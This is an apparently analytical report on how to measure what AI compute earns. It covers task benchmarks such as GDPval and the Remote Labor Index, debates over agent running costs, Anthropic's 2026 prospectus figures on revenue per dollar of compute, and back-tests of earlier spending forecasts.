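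AI helped much less with tasks that needed other software, such as drawing up a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, or extracting figures from several PDFs of over 100 pages each. It raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on the analytical tasks and by $0.34 a minute on these, an increase that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

That result is weak evidence about agents, AI systems that operate software themselves. Participants used a text-only chat window with limited access to tools, so they did the clicking and copying. Merali acknowledges that the design may therefore underestimate current models. Chat experiments with half-hour tasks also can't measure the value of handing over a job that takes days.

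### Tests of whole jobs

Tests of finished work measure what a model produces without a person's help. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and the tasks took an expert about seven hours on average. Other people in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The value of a task is the wages an expert would have earned for doing it.

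When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These percentages aren't the shares of the wage bill that models could save, because someone has to check which work is good. Suppose checking a seven-hour task takes an hour and a half, and an expert redoes from scratch whatever fails. At a success rate of 48%, the job takes 5.1 hours of expert time on average, which saves 27%. At 83%, it takes 2.7 hours, which saves 62%. Below 21%, using the model takes longer than doing the task without it, and even a perfect model saves only 79% unless checking gets faster.

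The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses a stricter test. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025 the most successful agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six projects, or 2.5%.

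That agent is more than a year old, so its score is a poor guide to what agents can earn now. Comparing the two tests is still useful because both date from the same autumn. The best systems matched an expert about half the time on well-specified tasks of about a day, but almost never delivered a whole freelance project that a client would pay for. A forecaster who converted the first score into wages would have predicted a market many times larger than the second score implies.

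A pass rate also leaves out how bad the failures are. One failed report may need an hour of corrections and another a complete rewrite, but both count the same. A company can't easily hand the checking to the same model, because models used as graders tend to favour their own output.

### Which vision tasks are worth automating

Even when a model can do a task, it may be cheaper to have a person do it. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the costs for computer vision. For each job that involves looking at things, it estimates how accurate a system would have to be, what the system would cost to build and maintain, and what wages the system would save.

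In one example, a bakery has five bakers on $48,000 a year who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredient quality. A perfect camera system would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and run. Across the economy, automation was cost-effective for only 23% of the wages that employers spend on vision tasks. The other 77% went to work that was technically suitable for AI but too small in each firm to cover the fixed cost.

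The bakery shows why a lower error rate or a longer time horizon doesn't always make a model more valuable. Even a perfect model wouldn't be worth installing there. The baker would benefit from a cheaper installation, or from a supplier that spread the cost over a thousand bakeries. General-purpose models help lower the cost to each firm, since a firm can use one without training its own. The 23% therefore depends on how firms bought vision systems at the time as well as on what the systems could do.

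### The hourly cost of an agent

Running costs can also cancel the value of better models. Toby Ord pointed out that METR's time horizons don't account for the cost of running a model on each task. His *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need. If time horizons and the cost of these tasks both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same, but if the cost grows faster than the horizons, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they take on longer work.

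Ord used a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against the money it may spend on a task. The horizon first grows faster than spending, then flattens out. At their most economical points, models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Models cost much more per hour on their longest tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

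Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that the costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would fall increasingly far behind METR's trend. He cautioned that the chart had few models and that the costs of OpenAI's newer ones looked high, perhaps because METR had estimated them from the prices of an older model, o1.

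A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, used METR's data on individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. For tasks that each model completed near its time horizon, the analysis divided the cost of the run by the cost of a person. The median ratio was about 3%, and it didn't rise as horizons went from minutes to hours. Counting only successes that cost less than one thirty-second of the human price hardly changed the trend, with horizons still doubling about every three months.

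Most of the disagreement comes from Ord dividing the budget in METR's chart by the horizon. That budget is the amount allowed for any single task. A model has to succeed at some tasks much longer than the horizon to reach it, and the budget has to cover the most expensive of those. In the LessWrong data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. According to the reply, the overestimate is 9 to 64 times, depending on the model.

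The LessWrong figures better measure the cost of a typical successful run, and they cover more models. But they leave out some of what a buyer pays for, because the 3% counts only successful runs, and models probably succeed more often on cheap tasks. Including failed runs raised the cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs cost a lot, but made little difference for most other models.

The larger omission is the cost of human checking. For example, a two-hour task might cost $240 if an engineer does it. Using the agent costs 3% of that, or $7.20, and it succeeds half the time. The engineer takes 20 minutes to check the result, which costs $40, and does the whole task if the agent has failed.

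| Agent's running cost | Success rate | Average total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.20 | 50% | $167 | 30% |
| Free | 50% | $160 | 33% |
| $72 | 50% | $232 | 3% |
| $7.20 | 80% | $95 | 60% |

When an agent costs 3% as much as a human, making it more reliable doubles the saving, while making it cheaper adds almost nothing. But if Ord were right about the trend and the agent's cost rose tenfold, the saving would nearly disappear. According to the LessWrong reply, companies could retry failed tasks. Retrying helps less than it seems to, because most models either always succeed or always fail at a given METR task.

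Reliability matters even more as tasks get longer. In an essay in *The Scaling Series*, Ord fitted METR's results with a simple rule that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this rule to argue that an agent's cost per success rises exponentially with task length, while a person's rises only in proportion to it.

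If an agent's running costs are 3% of a person's, checking is free and attempts are independent, the agent is cheaper for tasks up to about five half-lives long. With a half-life of two hours, the limit is about ten hours. Cutting the running cost by 90% raises the limit to only 17 hours, whereas a half-life ten times as long raises it to 100 hours. Ord cautioned that the constant failure rate fits METR's set of tasks and might not fit others.

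In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a reader raised with Ord OpenAI's argument that the value of better models grows exponentially along with their cost. At a fixed wage, doubling the length of a task doubles its value, so value per task has grown as fast as horizons. That value can pay for the compute only if the agent's hourly cost stays well below the wage on every task, since the company pays for inference each time.

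## Calculating revenue per dollar of compute

Wage comparisons estimate what a customer could save by using a model, but a developer can pay for compute only with money from customers or, in the meantime, from investors. Anthropic, a leading developer that makes the Claude models, made its accounts public on October 26, 2026, when it filed a prospectus for a share sale with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It filed an amended version on November 2 that added its third-quarter results. Anyone can use these figures to calculate Anthropic's revenue per compute dollar, which is its revenue divided by its compute expense over the same period.

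Revenue per dollar of compute is easy to miscalculate. Anthropic can appear to earn $1.60 or $3.70 for each dollar of compute over the same year, depending on which revenue is counted.

### The procedure

1. Choose the revenue. Recognized revenue is what the company earned by delivering its service during the period. An annualized run rate takes a short recent stretch of sales, often a month, and scales it up to a year.
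2. Choose the compute bill, either inference alone or inference together with training and experiments.
3. Match the periods, so that revenue and compute cover the same months.
4. Divide revenue by compute expense to get the average return.
5. Divide the change in revenue from one period to the next by the change in compute expense to get the marginal return.

A fast-growing company's run rate is far higher than its revenue in any past year. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, estimates that the company's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's recognized revenue for the twelve months to September was about $35.3 billion and its compute expense was about $21.8 billion, or $1.60 of revenue per dollar of compute. Dividing the $80 billion run rate by the same compute expense gives $3.70, but this compares October's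 sales with expenses that date back to when the company was much smaller.

Recognized revenue also depends on accounting choices. Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic counts the full amount these customers pay as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic, First Read* that the prospectus uses this gross method. US accounting rules allow some companies to use a net method, which counts only the money they keep. If 30% of sales went through cloud companies that kept a fifth of the money, Anthropic's revenue would be 6% lower by the net method. A forecaster should adjust for this before comparing Anthropic with a developer that reports net revenue.

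The choice of compute bill makes a much larger difference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, alongside revenue of $16.286 billion. Most of the expense went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (inference), according to an estimate reported in Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Revenue was therefore at least 5.4 times inference spending but only 1.8 times the whole bill.

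The inference ratio is useful for deciding whether to sell more of an existing model. At 5.4, each sale brings in much more than the cost of the compute it uses. But a cost-limit forecast is about whether developers can keep paying for bigger training runs, so it should divide revenue by total compute spending. Counting only the final training run of each released model would leave out most of the development cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. It also estimated that most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and other runs that never became a released model.

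Revenue per dollar of compute also depends on whether a company rents or buys its computers. Anthropic has rented nearly all of its computing, so the cost shows up as an expense straight away. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was just $482 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). A company that buys its own chips spreads their cost over several years, which makes its ratio look better during rapid growth. Tully reports that Anthropic is starting to buy chips for some data centers, so its ratio may rise in the next few years without any change in what customers pay or how much computing they use.

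### Anthropic's figures

The amended filing gives quarterly revenue, but news reports of it give compute expense only for the first half and the third quarter. The first two quarters can be separated using the second-quarter ratio of revenue to compute expense, which Anthropic publishes as "compute efficiency" and Tully reports was 2.08. Dividing second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion by 2.08 gives compute expense of about $5.56 billion, which leaves about $3.39 billion for the first quarter. An independent figure supports this estimate. Quartz (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in May that compute cost 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter, a ratio of 1.41.

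| Quarter | Revenue | Compute expense | Average return | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | 0.68 | – |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | about $2.96 billion | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | about $3.39 billion | 1.40 | about 6 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | about $5.56 billion | 2.08 | 3.15 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 1.72 | 1.25 |

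(Tully gives both 67 cents and 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025. The table uses 0.69. With 67 cents, the marginal return for the following quarter would be about 8.)

Over the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic took in 58 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, and investors covered the rest. By the second quarter of 2026, it was taking in more than two dollars. According to Sacra, its operations used $2 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025 and generated $6.6 billion in the same months of 2026.

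The third quarter shows why a forecaster needs both ratios. Anthropic's revenue averaged $1.72 per dollar of compute. But compared with the quarter before, it spent $4.31 billion more on compute and took in $5.40 billion more revenue, or only $1.25 for each extra dollar of compute.

Whether $1.25 is enough to cover the added costs depends on how much Anthropic's other expenses rose. Total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The increase includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, expenses other than compute rose by about $0.6 billion, or 15 cents for each extra dollar of compute. The break-even marginal return was therefore about $1.15, slightly below Anthropic's $1.25. The company's operating result fell from a $974 million profit to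 a $567 million loss, but without the donation charge it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

About $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing, which became more expensive to the company on paper as its valuation rose. A forecaster who used the net loss to measure returns to compute would wrongly conclude that they fell whenever investors became more optimistic.

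Marginal returns vary so much from quarter to quarter that a single quarter's figure is of little use. Suppose a forecaster treated revenue as value and read the quarters as points on the curve from the profit calculation, V = B·C^β. In the second quarter of 2026, compute rose 64% and revenue 144%, which gives a β of 1.8 and no limit on profitable spending. In the third, compute rose 78% and revenue 47%, which gives a β of 0.67 and a definite limit. The technology did not change that much in three months. Comparing the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025 gives a marginal return of 2.0. This year-over-year measure is steadier, but it would be slow to show a real turning point.

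OpenAI's accounts are less complete. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a 2025 financial statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, so OpenAI earned around 80 cents for each dollar it paid Microsoft. This only approximates its revenue per dollar of compute, because OpenAI also rents from other companies and some of its payments to Microsoft may not be for computing. Anthropic's ratio for the whole of 2025 was about 0.62, so neither company's revenue that year covered all the computing behind its products.

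### Why the extra dollar earned less

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to the donation charge and to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as writing that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts. The short-term compute made up about half of the quarter's bill. Anthropic did not say how much more it cost.

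Customers also paid less. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The table shows how much of the fall these two changes could explain, assuming short-term compute cost 50% more than the same compute under a long contract.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Average return | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.7 | 1.3 |
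| Adding back the price reductions | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Short-term compute at long-contract prices | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Both | 2.1 | 2.3 |

With a 50% premium, the higher price of compute accounts for the whole fall in the average return and much of the fall in the marginal return. The price cuts account for little. Even the small effect in the table is an overestimate, because customers would have used less at the old prices.

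The second quarter may also have looked better than it was. Analytics Drift, a newsletter, cites a filing by SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month at the full rate. Anthropic paid a reduced rate in May and June, while it was moving onto the new machines. If the discount totaled $1.2 billion, the second-quarter ratio at the full rate would have been 1.71, and there would have been no fall. However, Anthropic may have had fewer machines to use in those months, in which case the lower rate wasn't really a discount. Accounting rules may also have spread the benefit over the length of the contract.

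Training models that Anthropic hadn't yet released also lowers the ratio, because the cost comes before the revenue. Suppose a third of each quarter's bill goes to serving customers and the other two thirds to training models that start bringing in revenue one quarter later. Comparing revenue with the compute that produced it then gives an average return of 2.8 in the second quarter and 2.4 in the third. Both are higher than the published ratios, as expected when the bill is growing quickly, but the return still falls. A longer delay would change these figures, and outsiders can't tell how long it is.

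How long the fall lasts depends on which explanation is right. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open, and TechCrunch thought the dip in margins was more likely to be temporary than lasting. That is reasonable, but the expensive compute was still a real cost. If demand keeps exceeding what Anthropic ordered a year or two earlier, the company will have to keep buying compute at short notice and paying a premium each time. A supply limit would also first show up in a developer's accounts as rising compute prices.

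The pessimistic explanation is that customers are running out of new uses. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, considers both possibilities and thinks near-saturation of demand for products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would leave the company struggling to pay for its commitments. Some evidence points the other way. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Customers outside the five largest supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue, compared with about 75% over the nine months.

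However, Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose only 23% in about three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. These are outside estimates, and Anthropic left the October figure blank in its amended filing. If they are about right, the slowdown continued into the fourth quarter, when contracts Anthropic has already signed will increase its compute bill.

### Compute and revenue growing together

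In January 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, argued in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's revenue had directly tracked the compute available to it. Her figures for capacity and annualized revenue were:

| Year | Compute capacity | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
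| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, so revenue per gigawatt hardly changed. Friar also claimed that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

The revenue column in Friar's table is a run rate. OpenAI's recognized revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, about a third less than the table's $20 billion. Run rates can still be compared over time if the method stays the same, but dividing the $20 billion by a year's compute expense would overstate revenue per dollar. The table also measures compute in gigawatts of electrical capacity, and the cost of a gigawatt can change. The table therefore doesn't show that revenue kept up with spending.

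Ord and his readers had been arguing over a similar claim, that the value of better models rises along with their cost. If value and cost always multiply by the same factor, a developer's average return stays constant and its marginal return equals the average, as in Friar's table. If Ord and *Agent economics* are right that costs rise faster than value on longer tasks, the average return should fall as customers hand over longer tasks.

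So far Anthropic's accounts fit the view of Ord's critics better than his own. The return on each dollar of compute roughly tripled between the first nine months of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while models' time horizons kept getting longer. But customers choose which tasks to give a model, and they presumably avoid those where it costs more than a person. Revenue could therefore grow for some time on tasks well within the models' abilities, even if Ord were right about the cost of the longest tasks models can manage. The problem he describes would appear in the accounts only when developers needed to sell those longest tasks to pay for further growth.

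The match between compute and revenue also does not establish that one causes the other. A developer might, for example, have a rule of ordering compute worth half the revenue it expects. If its revenue triples every year only because its researchers find better algorithms, its compute will triple every year too, and its revenue per dollar of compute will stay at 2, even if half of the new machines sit idle. The constant ratio results from the budgeting rule and does not measure what the last machine contributed.

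Real developers behave a bit like this. They order data centers based on revenue forecasts, and the investors who pay for compute also look at revenue. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who pay for what they use, so when those customers send more work, the extra demand causes Anthropic to use more inference compute. New models, new products and price changes arrive at the same time and affect both demand and compute.

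Friar's causal claim is most plausible when a developer is turning customers away or limiting their usage, because extra compute then brings in revenue almost automatically. Anthropic's short-term purchases are weak evidence that it was in this position in the third quarter, since a company with spare machines would have no reason to pay a premium for $5.0 billion worth of compute. Some of that compute may have gone into training, though.

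A better test would use changes in compute that have nothing to do with demand. If a data center ordered two years ago opened three months late because of a construction problem, revenue during the delay could be compared with revenue after it opened, with the same model on sale at the same price. For training compute, the equivalent is a product test like the one eBay's translation switch made possible, comparing two models that differ mainly in how much compute was used to train them. A developer has the data for both tests, while outsiders mostly have three or four data points that show an upward trend.

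### What revenue counts and misses

Revenue is a better measure of value than benchmark error because customers have paid it, but some of them may not value the product at its full cost. In 2025 Anthropic's customers paid about 62 cents for each dollar of compute, and investors made up the difference. Those customers might buy far less at a price that covers the cost. The problem was smaller for Anthropic in 2026, when revenue exceeded the whole compute bill, but some of its customers may be selling below cost themselves. Some are startups that build Claude into their own products, and if they sell at a loss, part of what they pay Anthropic is their investors' money. The prospectus figures don't show how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from those investors and how much from users.

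Suppliers that are also investors further complicate the calculation. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, and that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Anthropic said that $15 billion of the $65 billion funding round it announced in May 2026 was previously committed money from the largest cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon. Google has also invested in Anthropic, which has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud.

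These investments don't count as revenue for Anthropic, so they don't directly inflate its ratio, but they do inflate its suppliers' sales figures. If a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer that then spends the money on its cloud, the cloud company reports $5 billion in AI computing sales even though no one outside the two companies has paid for anything. A forecaster who measures output by cloud revenue will count those sales as demand. The investment may still affect the developer's ratio, because a supplier that expects to profit from its stake can afford to charge the developer less for compute than it would charge a customer it hadn't invested in.

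Competition has the opposite effect and makes revenue understate value. Anthropic's $600 million of price reductions gave customers the same work for less money. In the earlier example of the two-hour programming task, using an agent that costs $7.20 to run saves the customer $73 on average, after allowing for checking and failures. If the developer charges little more than the running cost, it collects about a tenth of that saving. A developer with no rivals could charge much more for the same model.

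Customers who can switch easily make this worse for the developer. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic started selling a competing legal product. Spellbook's customers presumably still got their contracts reviewed, so hardly anything changed for the economy, but revenue moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. A single developer's ratio therefore reflects market share as well as the returns to compute, and adding up several developers gives a better picture of the technology.

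Free use also lowers the ratio. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many of them pay nothing. Their questions add to OpenAI's inference bill but not to its revenue, unless the company can earn money from advertising, which it began testing on its free and cheapest plans. Revenue excludes the value those users get. That is correct for predicting whether a developer can afford its next model, until the developer finds a way to charge for that value.

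Some revenue may also disappear for reasons unrelated to compute. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Removing them all would have lowered the third-quarter ratio by about 0.1, or slightly less after subtracting the compute they used.

### Commitments that are not yet expenses

By November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. None of this belongs in the ratio until the company uses the capacity and records the cost, but the payment dates matter a great deal for a forecast. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045.

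Anthropic has already ordered $69.8 billion of compute for the coming year. Four quarters like the third quarter of 2026 would bring in $67.8 billion, so with no further growth, its revenue would not quite cover that compute, even before paying any staff. To keep the ratio of revenue to compute spending at 1.72, it would need about $120 billion of revenue that year. The remaining $377.7 billion due before 2031 averages about $116 billion a year, which would require about $200 billion of annual revenue at the same ratio. Williams similarly concludes that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars.

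If revenue instead stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, it would total about $288 billion, $159 billion less than the commitments for that period. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it hopes to raise more by selling shares. It could therefore survive a stall of a year or two but not one of four years, unless it got out of some contracts.

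Anthropic can get out of only some of its compute contracts. Tully counted seven large contracts worth $630 billion in the October version of the prospectus and found 70% of that value non-cancellable. The SpaceX contracts are more flexible and allow an exit or a change on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Customers have promised Anthropic much less in return, and its contracted revenue not yet earned stood at $13.8 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, makes the same comparison. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, quotes the company's warning that its revenue is "primarily consumption-based" and that long-term contracts don't cover much of it.

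Long contracts can keep a developer from cutting its compute spending when the next dollar earns less than a dollar. Once Anthropic has signed a non-cancellable contract, it pays the same whether or not it uses the compute, so it will use the compute for anything that brings in some revenue. Its marginal return could fall below 1 while its compute expense kept rising for years. A forecaster who watches only spending would miss the limit, and would do better to watch the value of new commitments, which the company can still reduce.

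Investors have so far been willing to wait. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic, Hutcheson (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth in compute. MarketWatch quotes an estimate by Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, that Anthropic's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up. That fall of about 11% is mild for a company that can't pay for its main input out of sales, and it would stay that small only if investors remained willing to cover the gap.

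### Returns to the economy and risks to lenders

A developer can earn a good return on compute while the wider economy gains little, and the reverse is also possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found that AI's measured contribution to GDP was still small relative to its measured capabilities.

Even a rise in GDP would be ambiguous evidence of a return on compute, because building a data center adds to GDP whether or not anyone later pays to use it. A return would show up as higher productivity.

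Anthropic's accounts are compatible with a small contribution. Its annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, which would be around 0.2% of US GDP even if every customer were American. Revenue from businesses also doesn't add to GDP one for one. If a bank spends $1 million on Claude and provides the same services as before, the $1 million is a cost of producing those services, and GDP doesn't rise by that amount. The economy gains if the bank can produce more or if the people whose work it no longer needs produce something else. Both take time, for the reason Brynjolfsson gave when he warned against generalizing from eBay. Productivity statistics also miss most of the benefit to free users.

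In a forecast of whether developers can keep buying compute, the small contribution to GDP is more a reason to worry about future revenue than to doubt current revenue. Companies can spend on AI for a few years while they experiment, but if their own output doesn't rise, they will eventually question why they are spending nine times as much as a year earlier.

The developer's ratio also leaves out risks to lenders and suppliers, such as those in Anthropic's arrangement with the chip company Broadcom. Dina reports that Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. A shortfall in Claude's sales could therefore cause Broadcom losses just as its other AI customers were cutting their orders.

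A lender also needs different evidence from a shareholder. A shareholder in a developer can accept a fair chance of failure in return for a chance of tenfold growth. A lender receives the same interest however well the company does and loses money if revenue falls short, so an estimate of how low the ratio could go while payments are due is much more useful to it than an average return of 1.72 in one quarter. Lenders and shareholders can also change their minds much faster than a data center can be canceled. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out computing for AI, fell more than 30% in October 2026 as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with revenue.

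## Testing each measure against what happened from 2018 to 2026

Anthropic's accounts show what a dollar of compute earned in 2026. Forecasters in 2018 and 2020 had nothing like them, so a fair comparison of output measures asks what each one would have predicted from the information available at the time. Investors call this back-testing, and it takes four steps:

1. Pick a date and ignore everything published after it.
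2. Write down the forecast that the measure implied, with a number, a unit and a deadline. If the forecaster gave no stopping rule, supply one and say so.
3. Compare the forecast with the outcome in the same unit. The cost of one training run isn't comparable with a company's yearly compute bill.
4. If the forecast failed, find the input that was wrong. If it came true, check whether it did so for the reason given.

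### Budget ceilings

Counting from July 2018, Carey's arithmetic implies that the cost of an experiment would reach the private ceiling of $20 billion between about March 2022 and February 2023. It would reach the government ceiling of $200 billion between May 2023 and July 2024, and growth of tenfold a year had to end by then.

It did end, but at a tiny fraction of those sums. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares several spending forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates. It reports that in 2023 Epoch AI put the most expensive training run so far above $35 million but below $100 million. That is at most ten times Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, whereas the trend would have meant 2,000 times.

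Carey had called the dates upper bounds and said the trend might stop sooner, for example if AI research turned out less useful economically than people expected. The trend did stop sooner, even though AI research turned out very useful. Sevilla and colleagues found that OpenAI's trend line had been too steep to begin with, which is part of the explanation.

Greg Brockman, who worked on the technology at OpenAI, made the opposite mistake. Carey quoted him telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that the trend would continue for five more years on proven hardware. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days gives a training run of about 270 million by mid-2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 230,000, less than a thousandth as much.

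Lohn and Musser wrote in January 2022 that the trend in training compute would break within two or three years at the latest, if it hadn't already. They had good evidence that it had. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, while the trend line for its release date was at 20,000. A design for a trillion-parameter model, published in 2021, would have needed 42,000, which put it about a year behind the line. They were right about the break, but the dates they are best known for assume a trend that developers had already fallen behind. Had the trend continued, a single model would have occupied every AI chip in every data center for three years by December 2025, and one training run would have cost as much as US GDP by June 2026. By comparison, Anthropic's entire compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was about $5.6 billion.

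Their other estimates were more accurate. Using OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws instead of the trend line, they calculated that a GPT-4 with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and cost about $200 million. The compute estimate was within a factor of two of what OpenAI used, though OpenAI chose a different design. They also warned that chip shortages could raise the price of compute, as Anthropic found in the third quarter of 2026.

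Neither ceiling ever limited spending. A budget ceiling can be back-tested only as a bound, and a bound 200 times higher than actual spending is of very little use to a forecaster.

### What the 2020 error projection implied

When Thompson and colleagues published their projection in July 2020, the best ImageNet system had an error rate of 11.5% and cost roughly $1 million to train. They didn't specify when developers would stop increasing spending, so this back-test assumes they stop when a tenfold increase no longer brings a noticeable improvement. The exponent behind the $100 billion figure implies that each tenfold increase in spending removes about 15% of the errors.

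| Training cost | Projected ImageNet error |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 11.5% |
| $10 million | 9.8% |
| $100 million | 8.3% |
| $1 billion | 7.0% |

A forecaster looking at this table would have expected the cost of training runs to level off in the tens of millions of dollars, and hardly anyone to pay for a run like the one in the last row.

That forecast was about right for image classifiers. Later records came from models with modest budgets, and nobody is known to have spent a billion dollars on ImageNet. But it was wrong for AI as a whole within about three years, because GPT-4 had already cost tens of millions of dollars and developers were planning to spend far more.

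The projection failed at step 2, which used image classification to represent everything that compute buys. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published GPT-3, a language model that cost more to train than the best image classifier. A careful forecaster in July 2020 could have seen that the largest training runs were for a kind of model the measure left out, but could not have known what such models would earn.

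### Cotra's guess about willingness to spend

The third kind of forecast estimates how much companies would pay for a chance at something very valuable. Ajeya Cotra made the best-known one in 2020, while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Her report estimated when the compute needed for transformative AI (AI that would change the whole economy) would become affordable, so she had to predict training budgets decades ahead.

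Hadshar sets out her reasoning. Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. That fitted the OpenAI trend and the resources of companies like Google, and she thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little. For 2040 she reasoned as follows:

- The leading companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, and their market value was around ten times that.
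- They could probably borrow up to half of their market value, so by 2040 one of them could spend hundreds of billions on a single project.
- The whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run.
- The final run could therefore cost about $100 billion.

Spending has to double about every 2.3 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years. After that, Cotra let spending grow until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, the same share Carey had used. Both forecasts start from company budgets, but Carey held the budgets fixed, while Cotra expected AI companies to take up a larger share of the economy if progress continued.

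Cotra's path started too steeply. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost perhaps $4.6 million, and the 2023 estimate was still under $100 million. Her forecast included runs that companies never release, which outsiders can't check. In August 2022 she thought the $1 billion run slightly less likely because a stock market fall had hit technology companies hard.

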